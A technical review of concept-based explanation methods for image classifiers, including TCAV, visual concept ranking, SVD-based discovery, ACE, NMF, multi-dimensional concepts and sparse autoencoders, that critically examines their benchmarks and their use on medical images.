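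For the class "striped triangles", only the concepts stripes and triangle scored high across layers when colour and shape were independent. When only triangles could be red, red also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues regard that score as false, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

Their inference is weaker than it looks, because if every red object is a triangle, a network can use red as extra evidence for triangles without making mistakes on such images. A researcher could settle the question by recolouring a striped blue square red, a combination absent from the training data, and checking whether the output for "striped triangles" rises.

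**Position.** Nicolson and colleagues measured how much weight an unpooled concept vector gives to each place in the image. When the probe images showed red objects only on the left, the vector's weight was concentrated on the left. Stripes at the edges or in the middle of photographs produced a similar pattern. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while the scores for those on the right often did not differ from chance. A concept vector can therefore represent position if the layer preserves it and the probe set varies it.

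Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a melanoma classifier, where the right answers are unknown. A ruler in the picture seemed to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another, and the accuracy of the ruler vectors from the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", its supposed opposite. Both were learned against images without vascular structures, so each may only indicate that such structures are present. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret the scores for the medical concepts.

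### How visual concept ranking works

Janizek and colleagues modelled their own benchmark on Elements. They needed it for visual concept ranking (VCR), which tests thousands of words on a multimodal model that answers in text. The procedure has four steps:

1. OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well each word fits each probe image. The vocabulary can contain 20,000 common English words, plus specialist terms.
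2. The target model processes each image together with a fixed prompt. For each word, ridge regression predicts the OpenCLIP scores from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The regression weights, scaled to length one, are the concept vector.
3. The program computes how fast the log-probability of a chosen answer, such as "malignant", changes along the vector, and averages this over the probe images.
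4. It repeats the process on resampled sets of probe images. A t-test then compares the average sensitivity with zero, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of words.

With 20,000 words, a concept needs a p-value below 0.0000025. This threshold is less strict than it sounds because, as with TCAV's t-test, the analyst can lower the p-value by repeating the process more often.

The method is fast because the slow steps don't depend on the vocabulary. With 328 skin photographs, a run took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and increasing the vocabulary from 500 to 20,000 words added only eight seconds.

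### Testing the ranking on drawn shapes

The benchmark has eight pairs of visual properties: red or green, one object or many, horizontal or vertical, square or circle, empty or filled, striped or solid, left or right, and top or bottom. For each pair, Janizek and colleagues made training sets of 400 drawn images labeled "positive" or "negative". They set the correlation between one property and the positive label to one of five levels, from −1 to 1, and gave the other property the opposite correlation.

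They then fine-tuned the last block of OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, on ten resampled versions of each set. This produced 400 models and, with two properties per model, 800 comparisons. They measured a property's true effect as the model's average probability of answering "positive" on test images with the property minus its average on images without it. The test set contained every combination of the two properties equally often, so neither property predicted the other.

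The overall correlation between VCR's sensitivities and the true effects was 0.53, so the sensitivities account for about 28% of the variation in the effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for each of six pairs, but there was no significant positive correlation for left or right or for top or bottom.

The failure on position may come from the word scores. Elements shows that a concept vector can encode position in a convolutional network, but VCR learns its vectors from OpenCLIP's scores, and "left" is harder to match to an image than "red". Alternatively, the activations at the end of the prompt may retain little information about position.

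For two of the six successes, empty or filled and striped or solid, the words that Janizek and colleagues had planned to use were not significant. They looked at the highest-ranked words and switched to "loops" and "spots" for one pair and "bars" and "cube" for the other. The new words describe the drawings sensibly, but choosing them after seeing the results makes the test easier. With the words chosen in advance, VCR worked on four of the eight pairs. In a real audit, an analyst would have to interpret such words without knowing the answer.

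VCR was also no better here than a much simpler method, which correlates OpenCLIP's word scores with the model's outputs across the test images, without using the model's activations or gradients. The simpler method's scores correlated slightly more strongly with the true effects than VCR's did. Janizek and colleagues expected this because the simpler method doesn't have to learn a vector from a limited number of images.

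VCR's advantage appeared when the probe images differed from the training images. Janizek and colleagues used the six pairs without position and made one property in each pair reliable and the other misleading:

| Property | Training images labelled positive | Training images labelled negative | Probe images labelled positive | Probe images labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
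| Misleading | 10% | 90% | 80% | 20% |

A model trained on these images should treat the misleading property as a sign of "negative", but in the probe set it usually accompanies "positive". Across 60 models, VCR gave the misleading property a negative effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlation method. Both methods were right about the reliable property in at least 98% of cases.

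This is good evidence that gradients show something about the model that correlations in the probe set can hide. The situation is realistic, because hospitals often audit models whose training data they have never seen. The scoring was lenient in checking only the sign of the effect. It also counted a negative effect as correct for every model, although the reliable property alone predicts the label perfectly and some models may have learned to ignore the other property.

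### Cues added to real images

A benchmark can come closer to practice by planting an artificial cue in real images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and required the model to reassign more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

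On the hand X-rays, where the classes were age groups, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but it struggled with the blur even when blur was listed. Blur, like contrast, affects large areas of an image, so RCAV's success with contrast on slides may not extend to every diffuse cue. When the planted cue was missing from the list, the other concepts' scores did not differ significantly between models that relied on the cue and models that did not.

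In a study using the dog photographs, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a breed classifier for use. Among people who knew what kinds of false cue to look for, the median rating of a faulty model was 2 with TCAV scores and 4 with no explanation. Among people without that knowledge, the medians were 3 with TCAV scores and 4 with no explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues did not find that they conclusively rejected the faulty models. For photographs, TCAV was much more useful for confirming a suspected false cue than for alerting people to one they did not suspect.

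### What altered images leave open about photographs

Planted cues are usually strong, because a benchmark only works if the network relies on them. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the network did not use the pasted object. An ordinary photograph classifier may combine many weak, overlapping cues, which a method that finds one dominant cue could still miss or misjudge.

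Many concepts in photographs also lack a single correct edit. A 3% increase in contrast is exactly defined, but a zebra without stripes could be white, black, grey or brown. Each version may change the zebra score by a different amount, because the change reflects the replacement coat as much as the loss of the stripes.

Image generators can make such edits on a large scale. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes editing instructions, applies them to images and records how the classifier's score changes. The results depend on the image editor changing only what the instruction specifies. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier, so it might add cars when asked for bicycles.

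They measured the error of generated edits on the bathroom and shower scenes, where the true effect was known. When the object appeared in 99% of one class and 1% of the other, the true effect was 0.69. Pairs of images generated from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, but edits of existing images gave 0.35. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, they had no exact edits, so they used another generator, StarGAN, as a substitute for the truth.

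Editing a photograph tests a concept score only if the researcher compares the score with the change in the classifier's output. Astolfi and colleagues removed concepts from photographs but instead compared importance scores before and after the removal. Their test can show whether vectors from real and generated examples behave alike, but not whether either kind gives correct scores, because both sets of scores come from the method under test.

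## Discovering concepts with singular value decomposition on ImageNet

All the methods described so far score only concepts that someone has chosen in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues left a planted cue off the list of concepts, the other concepts' scores did not show that the model relied on it. Regression concept vectors have the same weakness, because an analyst has to think of a concept, such as nucleus area, before measuring it.

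Graziani and colleagues, including all three researchers who introduced those vectors, call this problem experimenter bias and point out that nobody can list every possible concept.

In Graziani and colleagues' method, a program first finds directions that matter to the network's output, and then a person looks at the matching images and names what they have in common. This reverses the usual order, and the analyst needs no concept examples or measurements. Unlike an earlier discovery method, theirs doesn't cut images into segments, because they doubt that segmentation is reliable on medical images. They call the method CDISCO in their published code, and later papers use that name.

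### From activations to ranked directions

The analyst runs training images through the network and averages each channel over the image. Each image's averages form one column of a matrix Φ. Most experiments use Mixed 7b, a late layer of Inception V3, where each column holds 2,048 numbers. To save memory, Graziani and colleagues kept one in ten ImageNet training images, about 130 per class.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into three:

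Φ = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U, the singular vectors, are 2,048 orthogonal unit vectors, each giving a direction. Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the images activate each direction overall, and V holds the images' relative positions along each direction. The top direction accounts for the largest share of the activations' total squared size that any single direction can, and each later direction does the same for what remains.

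Graziani and colleagues describe the singular vectors as the directions of highest variance. This is exact only if the average activation is subtracted first, which their procedure doesn't do. Activations in this layer are never negative, so without the subtraction the top direction points roughly towards the average activation. Directions with nearly equal singular values are also unstable, because a slightly different sample of images can rotate them into one another.

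A direction can vary a great deal between images without affecting the prediction. The method therefore ranks directions by combining activations with gradients. It converts an image's activations *a* and the gradient of the class output, ∇h, to the new axes:

ã = Uᵀa and g̃ = Uᵀ∇h

It then multiplies the two lists axis by axis. Suppose there are only two axes, and an image has a rotated activation of (5, 1) and a rotated gradient of (0, 2). The products are 5 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 2 = 2. Axis 2 ranks above axis 1, even though the image has five times as much activation on axis 1, because a small change along axis 1 wouldn't alter the output.

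Each product estimates how much the output would fall if the image lost its activation along that axis. This is the same calculation as Schrouff and colleagues' integrated conceptual sensitivity with a baseline of zero, except that it uses the slope at one point instead of the average slope along the path. Because the output is a class probability, images that the network classifies with near certainty contribute little to the ranking.

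To find directions that are distinctive for a class, the method compares the class's average product with the average for images of all other classes:

z = (average in the class − average in other classes) / standard deviation in other classes

For example, one direction might have an average product of 3.0 for zebras and 2.9 for other images, with a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives a z-score of 0.1. Another direction with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a z-score of 2, so it ranks higher for zebras even though it contributes less to the output. The analyst keeps the highest-ranked directions for each class, often just one. Several classes can share a direction, and the code includes a function that lists them.

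The paper's formulas are inconsistent about whether to rotate or multiply first. The general version rotates the activations and gradients and then multiplies them, as above. The version for image classifiers multiplies them channel by channel and then rotates the product. If the axes in the two-axis example lie at 45 degrees to the original channels, multiplying first can give scores of about (1.4, 7.1) instead of (0, 2), so axis 1 gets a positive score although the output doesn't depend on it. Multiplying first would also make the ranking depend on the signs of the singular vectors, which are arbitrary because SVD can return either a vector or its opposite.

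The method isn't easy to reproduce from its code. The documentation marks the function that should run the whole procedure as "to implement", and Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, had to rewrite the gradient step for their benchmark. In that benchmark, CDISCO had the largest errors of seven methods on object photographs.

### Splitting mixed directions

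A single direction can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, so features have to share units. The top direction for "police van" responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs. An analyst who treated it as one concept might conclude that the classifier uses dogs to identify police vans.

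Graziani and colleagues separate the parts with a procedure that O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, a study by an overlapping team, developed for single neurons:

1. Collect the images with the highest values along the direction. The neuron study used 100.
2. Measure the distances between the images' pooled activations, and merge similar images into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold.
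3. Group the images again with k-means, a standard clustering method, using the number of clusters from step 2. Discard outliers and very small clusters, for instance those with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations in each remaining cluster to get a new concept vector.

For the police van, this produced one vector for the police markings and another for dog fur. Another singular vector split into vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The new vectors are no longer perpendicular, although the researchers had chosen SVD partly to get perpendicular concept vectors.

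The number of concepts the procedure finds depends on the threshold. In the study by O'Mahony and colleagues, one neuron responded to underwater photographs. The procedure separated scuba divers from general underwater scenes such as coral at the usual threshold, but merged them at a higher one. Neither grouping is wrong, so an analyst who reports how many concepts a direction contains must also report the threshold.

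Unlike the difference of means used for CAVs, averaging a cluster doesn't subtract the average of other images, so each concept vector includes activation that most photographs share. O'Mahony and colleagues found that images in a cluster were much more similar to their concept vector than to the original neuron's direction, but this is almost guaranteed because the vector is the average of those images.

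Graziani and colleagues applied the clustering to every neuron and every singular vector in Mixed 7b. Many neurons produced two or more clusters, while most singular vectors produced only one. They conclude that SVD makes it easier to isolate single concepts. In *DUNE*, however, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) rate principal component analysis, which is SVD after subtracting the average, as failing to produce units more coherent than the original ones. They rate O'Mahony and colleagues' clustering as effective.

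These findings may be compatible. Images in a single cluster lie within the chosen distance of one another in activation space, but a person may not see one concept in them. The clustering may also contribute more to the improvement than the SVD does.

### Concept maps and what they showed

To see what a direction represents, the analyst draws a concept map, which is the sum of all the channels' activation maps, each multiplied by that channel's coefficient in the concept vector. If the vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the activations at one position are 5 and 10, the concept map's value there is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. A mask then hides all but the fifth of the image with the highest values.

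For "zebra", the masks showed striped coats. One of the photographs that activated the direction most showed a restaurant menu with black and white stripes and no zebra, which supports interpreting the direction as stripes. The "bubble" direction responded to glossy reflections and round shapes. In ResNet-50, the "zebra" direction also responded to stripes but seemed to depend less on their colour, and the "bubble" direction responded to the round bellies of groups of birds.

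Earlier concept studies had also found stripes and vehicle parts, and Graziani and colleagues present the agreement as confirmation. It is reassuring that their method found these concepts without being given a list of them. But the main examples were classes that previous researchers had studied, so they don't show how often the method finds concepts that are both correct and unexpected.

Comparing just two classes gives more specific results. For rugby balls and soccer balls, Graziani and colleagues extracted three directions per class. They identified the top direction for rugby as the ball's shape, and the top two for soccer as the ball's pattern, then its shape. The maps also highlighted players' jerseys and socks, particularly for the third direction, as well as hands holding the ball in rugby and kicks in soccer. Jerseys and socks could be shortcuts, since the type of ball doesn't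 depend on whether a player is nearby.

These labels are still interpretations of heatmaps. A bright area around a rugby ball could reflect its shape, its leather or its colour. A counterfactual test could settle this, for example by putting a soccer ball's pattern on a rugby ball and recording how the two class scores change.

In a similar analysis of ten dog breeds, the maps mostly highlighted heads. For the Old English sheepdog, they did not highlight a woman standing in the picture. The beagle's map also covered the tail and paws. Graziani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network needs these to distinguish beagles from English foxhounds.

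### Can people recognise the concepts?

Thirty people were tested on whether the masks made sense to them. Each of ten questions showed four masked images for one concept and an intruder from another. Participants identified the intruder with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.2 for guessing. They also named concepts after seeing three masked images of each, and Graziani and colleagues judged all the names correct. More than 91% of participants agreed with the names that others had proposed, though agreement was lower for dog breeds.

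The result shows that these ten concepts looked consistent, but the task may have been easy because the concepts came from ten different classes. If four masks show pieces of zebras and the fifth shows part of a clock, people can spot the odd object without recognising any concept. Taking the intruder from another direction for the same class would make the test harder, and repeating it with masks from random directions would show how much of the accuracy comes from the method.

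The neuron study used a smaller test with eight participants, three of them experts. They found every intruder, but the test's questions also covered only the first few neurons in the layer. About ten examples are too few to estimate what share of a layer's 2,048 directions people could understand.

It is also somewhat unclear which vectors the thirty participants evaluated. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method that used only 1% of ImageNet's training images and had no clustering step. This workshop paper reports the same accuracy of 0.88 and links to the same questionnaire. The participants therefore probably saw unsplit singular vectors, in which case the result does not show whether splitting makes concepts clearer. The workshop paper also acknowledges that discovered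 directions are not guaranteed to be understandable.

### Removing the concepts

Graziani and colleagues next tested whether the network's predictions depend on the concepts. They covered the parts of each photograph where a concept's map was in the top 20%, starting with the class's highest-ranked concept. Covering one concept reduced accuracy by at least 80% for nearly 400 of the 1,000 classes, and covering five did so for 962. One concept was enough for five of the dog breeds, including the beagle and the golden retriever, while the border terrier required four.

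These numbers may reflect the loss of a large part of the photograph rather than the loss of a concept, because the experiment had no comparison with random masks of the same size. Each mask can hide a fifth of the picture, so five masks that don't overlap would hide all of it, and any classifier would fail on a blank image.

The masked pictures are also unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Graziani and colleagues recognise this problem, and it is one reason Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests in general.

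To avoid altering the images, Graziani and colleagues also removed concepts inside the layer. They set to zero the weights with the largest coefficients in the concept vector and compared the effect with zeroing random weights:

| Condition | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on 1,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.920 | 0.762 |
| Random weights set to zero | 0.89 | 0.734 |
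| Five concept directions removed | 0.785 | 0.676 |

Removing the concepts lowered accuracy on the test images by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for random removal. With 1,000 images, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the weights associated with the concepts matter more than average.

Subtracting (*a · u*)*u* from the activations *a* would remove the direction *u* and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Zeroing a channel's weight, however, also removes whatever else that channel carries. For the class "lionfish", the method zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights, or 10%, although the paper describes the cut-off as the top 20%.

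Random weights are also a weak baseline. SVD tends to give large coefficients to channels with large activations, and removing a very active channel will probably do more damage than removing a less active one, whatever it represents. A better control would choose random channels with similar activation levels.

The two removal experiments suggest very different levels of dependence on the concepts. The network kept 89% of its original test accuracy after five directions were removed from the layer, but almost every class lost at least 80% of its accuracy when five concepts were masked out of the images. Zeroing weights may leave part of a concept in other channels, but most of the difference is more likely due to the masks removing too much of the image.

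### Finding unusual training images

The directions can also help check a dataset. The method flags images whose values along these directions are far outside the usual range, and a person then inspects them. These inspections explained apparent errors on a drawing of a weasel that the network had labelled a comic book, a photograph containing both a shovel and a lawn mower, and a close-up of ants on wood that the network had classified as a cliff.

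The evidence that the method finds such images better than chance is weaker. The network's accuracy was 0.90 on the training images flagged by the method and 0.92 on those flagged using random neurons or directions. It is hard to judge whether this small difference is reliable because the paper gives contradictory figures for how many images were flagged. In the workshop paper's check on 1,000 validation images, accuracy was 0.73 on the flagged images and 0.78 on the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

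### Use on medical images

No one appears to have since tested the method on medical data. In AIhub's *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), an interview about the work, Graziani named healthcare, biology and chemistry as areas for future research. The published code covers ImageNet and tabular data, and Kumar and Ahuja's later benchmark used photographs of objects and faces.

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) could have used SVD to look for shortcuts in skin, bowel and chest images. They mention it among the available discovery methods but represent the shortcuts with CAVs and single neurons. They caution that when a method splits up the activations, someone still has to inspect the directions to find the one that represents an artefact, and there may not be one. SVD finds directions that account for much of the activations across the whole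 dataset, so a rare artefact, such as a ruler in a few skin photographs, could be spread over many directions.

The closest medical work is *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence*, which predates CDISCO. The researchers cut tissue images into patches, reduced a network's activations to 50 principal components and grouped the patches into 15 clusters. They ranked the clusters by the network's risk scores but did not use gradients to test whether the output depended on each pattern. A pathologist then examined 25 random patches from each cluster without knowing the patients' details or the network's predictions. Naming the clusters took a specialist, whereas most people can recognise zebra stripes or a police logo.

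## Other ways to discover concepts and what each assumes about the images

Singular value decomposition treats concepts as perpendicular directions in a layer. Other discovery methods make different assumptions, some of which hold for photographs but not for tissue slides or scans.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the collection of example images for TCAV with a method called ACE, which handles one class at a time:

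1. Cut about 50 images of the class into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Do this at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Stretch each segment to the network's input size and run it through the network.
3. Cluster the segments whose activations lie close together, and remove outliers.
4. Use each cluster as the examples for one concept, and compute its TCAV score.

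Applied to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Of 50 training images checked, 48 contained a jersey. Schrouff and colleagues found that the ball ranked highest in EfficientNet-B3, so the ranking may depend on the network or the importance score.

The clusters looked consistent to people. Thirty participants picked the intruder from six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about what the clusters meant, and on average 56% described a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

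ACE assumes that the edges of a segment separate one meaningful thing from another. A change of colour often marks the edge of an object in a photograph, but in stained tissue almost everything is pink or purple, and a tumour can grow into healthy tissue without a clear border. Some diagnostic patterns, such as how well the cells form tubes, also involve many cells that colour-based segmentation would separate. On a chest X-ray, the heart, ribs and lungs overlap in the same pixels.

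The stretching in step 2 is another problem for medical images. A wheel is recognisable at any size, but pathologists grade tumours partly by how large the nuclei are. ACE removes much of this size difference when it stretches small and large nuclei to the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportions.

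### Clustering tiles of tissue

*CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) avoids both problems by cutting scanned tumour slides into equal square tiles. It studies models that predict whether a tumour carries human papillomavirus (HPV), which affects prognosis and treatment. A slide is too large to process at once, so these models encode thousands of small tiles, give each an attention weight, and combine them into one prediction.

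CLEAR-HPV uses k-means to sort the tiles' activations into ten clusters. In one version, tiles with more attention have more influence on the clusters. It then describes each slide by the share of its tiles in each cluster. To classify a slide, it adds up the shares of the clusters that were more common in HPV-positive training slides and compares the total with a threshold.

A clinician's review matched five of the clusters to known tissue types. One was basaloid carcinoma, which is typical of HPV-positive tumours, and another was keratinising carcinoma, which is typical of HPV-negative ones. Qin and colleagues then tested how well the ten numbers predicted HPV status on 106 slides of head and neck cancer:

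| Input to the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.863 |
| Ten clusters, all tiles equal | 0.889 |
| Ten clusters, weighted by attention | 0.843 |
| Ten clusters from the general tile encoder | 0.847 |

The standard deviations across the ten test folds ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, so none of these methods is clearly better than the others. Ten tissue shares evidently keep most of the predictive information. But the method in the last row uses features from before the HPV model processed them, and it did about as well. Good predictions therefore don't show that the clusters reflect the HPV model's reasoning, because the clusters could just describe the disease. However, Qin and colleagues report that clusters from the HPV model separated the two groups of patients more cleanly.

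The results on other hospitals' slides are weaker than they look. On cervical cancer, CLEAR-HPV's positive predictions were right 96% of the time, but 138 of the 146 patients were HPV-positive, so labelling everyone positive would achieve about 95%. AUROC, which can't be raised this way, was 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the original model. In another head and neck dataset, accuracy rose from 0.70 to between 0.82 and 0.90, but all of those patients were HPV-negative, so labelling everyone negative would achieve an accuracy of 1.

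The method assumes that each tile shows mainly one pattern and that the tile's position doesn't matter. These assumptions are reasonable for tissue, where the same patterns recur across a slide. They suit photographs less well, because a square cut from a street scene may contain part of a face and part of a hedge.

### Splitting activations into non-negative parts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, divide up the activations instead of the image. Each position in a layer's channel maps provides a list of numbers, one per channel. Their method, ICE, stacks the lists from every position in every image into a matrix V and approximates it with two smaller matrices:

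V ≈ SP, with no negative numbers in S or P

Each row of P is a concept vector, and S records how much of each concept is present at each position. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

Suppose the activations at one position are (4, 2, 3) and the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The position then contains 2 units of the first concept and 3 of the second. If the class score weights the three channels by 0.5, 1 and −1, one unit of the first concept adds 2 to the score and one unit of the second subtracts 1. The total is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1, the same as the score computed directly from the channels. This calculation is exact only when the rest of the network consists of averaging and a weighted sum, as it does after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

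In NMF, the amounts and the vectors can't be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. With SVD, a large positive amount of one direction can cancel a negative amount of another, which makes each direction harder to interpret alone. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, principal component analysis and clustering on ImageNet and CUB, and people found the NMF concepts the easiest to understand.

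*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to the activations of square image crops, and can repeat the process to split a concept into sub-concepts. It ranks the concepts by varying the amounts of all of them at random and measuring how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. It also draws a map for each concept. When ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants to shovel snow, which could explain the mistake, although "ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of the example crops.

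CRAFT's concepts can include things that are common in a class's images but irrelevant to the class score. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, therefore discard positions that don't support the class before applying NMF. To test four concepts for a class, they stacked four image crops, one per concept, into a single picture, using only crops that the network did not assign to the class. ResNet-50 assigned this picture to the class for 911 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

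The network gave "basketball" a probability of 0.87 from a combination of only two crops, one of a numbered jersey and the other of feet on a sports hall floor. This supports ACE's finding that jerseys matter, in a different network.

Their method initially failed on the Alaskan malamute, with the network labelling the combined picture "Siberian husky", a breed that looks similar. When they looked for activations that distinguished the two breeds, the probability of "Alaskan malamute" rose from 0.26 to 0.81. Similar diseases may need the same kind of direct comparison.

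NMF's main assumption is about the network rather than the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that CRAFT requires non-negative activations, which any network has after a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most convolutional networks include this step, whatever kind of image they classify. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them, often have negative activations. NMF can only add non-negative parts, so the closest it can get to a negative activation is zero. This limits its use in medicine, where many newer image encoders are transformers.

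### Concepts with more than one dimension

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents each concept by a group of directions, called a subspace. This lets one concept include both a wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen from the front, which may activate different channels. A single vector could only approximate both. The method clusters the activations from many image positions and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions within each cluster. One further subspace holds whatever the concepts leave out.

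Any activation is then the sum of one piece per concept plus the leftover piece. If only a weighted sum follows the layer, the contributions of these pieces add up to the class score, apart from any constant term. For example, a zebra score of 10 might consist of 5 from stripes, 3 from grass and 2 from the leftover. The leftover always makes up the difference between the concepts' total and the score, so its size matters more than the fact that the sum is exact.

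MCD doesn't need non-negative activations or object boundaries, so in principle it suits both photographs and medical images. However, people find its concepts hard to tell apart. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues address this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* with HU-MCD, which first divides each image using Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. It then passes each segment's outline through the network along with the image, and most layers exclude values that come only from pixels outside the outline. Objects therefore keep their original size instead of being stretched.

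Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people highlighted parts of ImageNet photographs and asked which of five concepts each part belonged to. Participants were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, and guessing would give 20%. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised all three figures a little. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found human hands as a concept, a possible shortcut for the classifier.

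Preserving size would help with nuclei, but HU-MCD still depends on good outlines. Segment Anything was trained on human-annotated masks, and Grobrügge and colleagues tested it only on photographs. Its segments may not follow glands, inflamed tissue or a faint shadow on a lung.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of concept vectors and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In its standard form, it computes

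z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂z + b₂

where *a* is the original activation, *z* holds the amount of each concept, and *â* is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a concept vector. Training minimises the squared difference between *a* and *â* plus a penalty on the total of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero.

Like NMF, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses only non-negative amounts of each concept, but its concept vectors can contain negative numbers. It can therefore write (3, −2) as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1), and it works on transformers. It assumes that each activation is close to a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. It also needs enough images to learn thousands of these vectors, which is easier with photographs than with scans of a rare disease.

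In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images, and had a language model describe each concept from the images that activated it most. To decide whether a concept was essential to a class, they hid the part of the image that matched the concept, then showed only that part, and recorded how CLIP's confidence changed. They counted a concept as a bias if it was common in a class but not essential to it. For example, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtle images were taken on beaches, and only 15% underwater. Such a bias is a possible shortcut, but finding out whether a particular classifier uses it requires a separate test.

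In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Merlin, a vision-language model for three-dimensional CT scans. They built a vocabulary from a standard database of medical terms and expanded it with ChatGPT. They labelled each SAE concept with the term whose text coordinates in Merlin were most similar to the concept vector. They then used MedGemma, a medical language model, to classify the 25 most active concepts as supported, contradicted or left uncertain by each patient's radiology report.

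| Dataset | Scans | Median share of concepts that the report supported |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin Plus | 25,494 | 0.30–0.35 |
| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | 9,262 | Below 0.1 |

On AbdomenAtlas, MedGemma judged more than 80% of the concepts in a typical scan to be unsupported or contradicted. Haque and colleagues attribute part of this to the reports, since radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings. The naming method may also contribute, because it always picks the closest term, even when none fits, and inherits any mismatch between images and text in Merlin. Without a comparison against randomly chosen terms, it is unclear how much better than chance 0.30 is. MedConcept describes what Merlin's activations contain but doesn't test whether a diagnosis depends on it.

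Three papers from 2026 apply SAEs to medical data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* reports anatomy-related concepts in general-purpose medical image models trained without labels. *Glyph* trains separate SAEs, each with 8,192 concepts, for scans, written reports and laboratory results, then combines their outputs into one description of the patient. It uses the same dictionaries, unchanged, on data from other hospitals. *EXPOSE* uses SAEs to make pathology models' output on tissue slides more consistent across data sources.

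*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) looks for concepts at several scales in general vision models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) both address whether people can understand the dictionary items, which is still an active question.

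### ConEx: proposing concepts in words, then locating them

The methods above find patterns first and name them afterwards. ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, starts with the names:

1. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" and "yellow legs" for the green heron.
2. GroundedSAM, a model that finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and meet a 20% threshold for overlap with the object.
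3. For each attribute, ConEx takes 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes. The concept vector is the difference of means. As in HU-MCD, the network ignores pixels outside the segment.
4. ConEx draws a concept map for each new image in the same way as the SVD method.
5. It multiplies this map by a second one from layer-wise relevance propagation. That technique starts with the class score and divides it among the numbers in each earlier layer according to how much they contributed.

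If the concept map is 0.8 at some position and the relevance there is 0.5, the result is 0.4. The result is zero where either value is zero, so the final map highlights only places where the concept is present and matters to the class. To combine the maps of several concepts, ConEx hides each concept in turn and weights its map by the relative drop in the class probability. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25.

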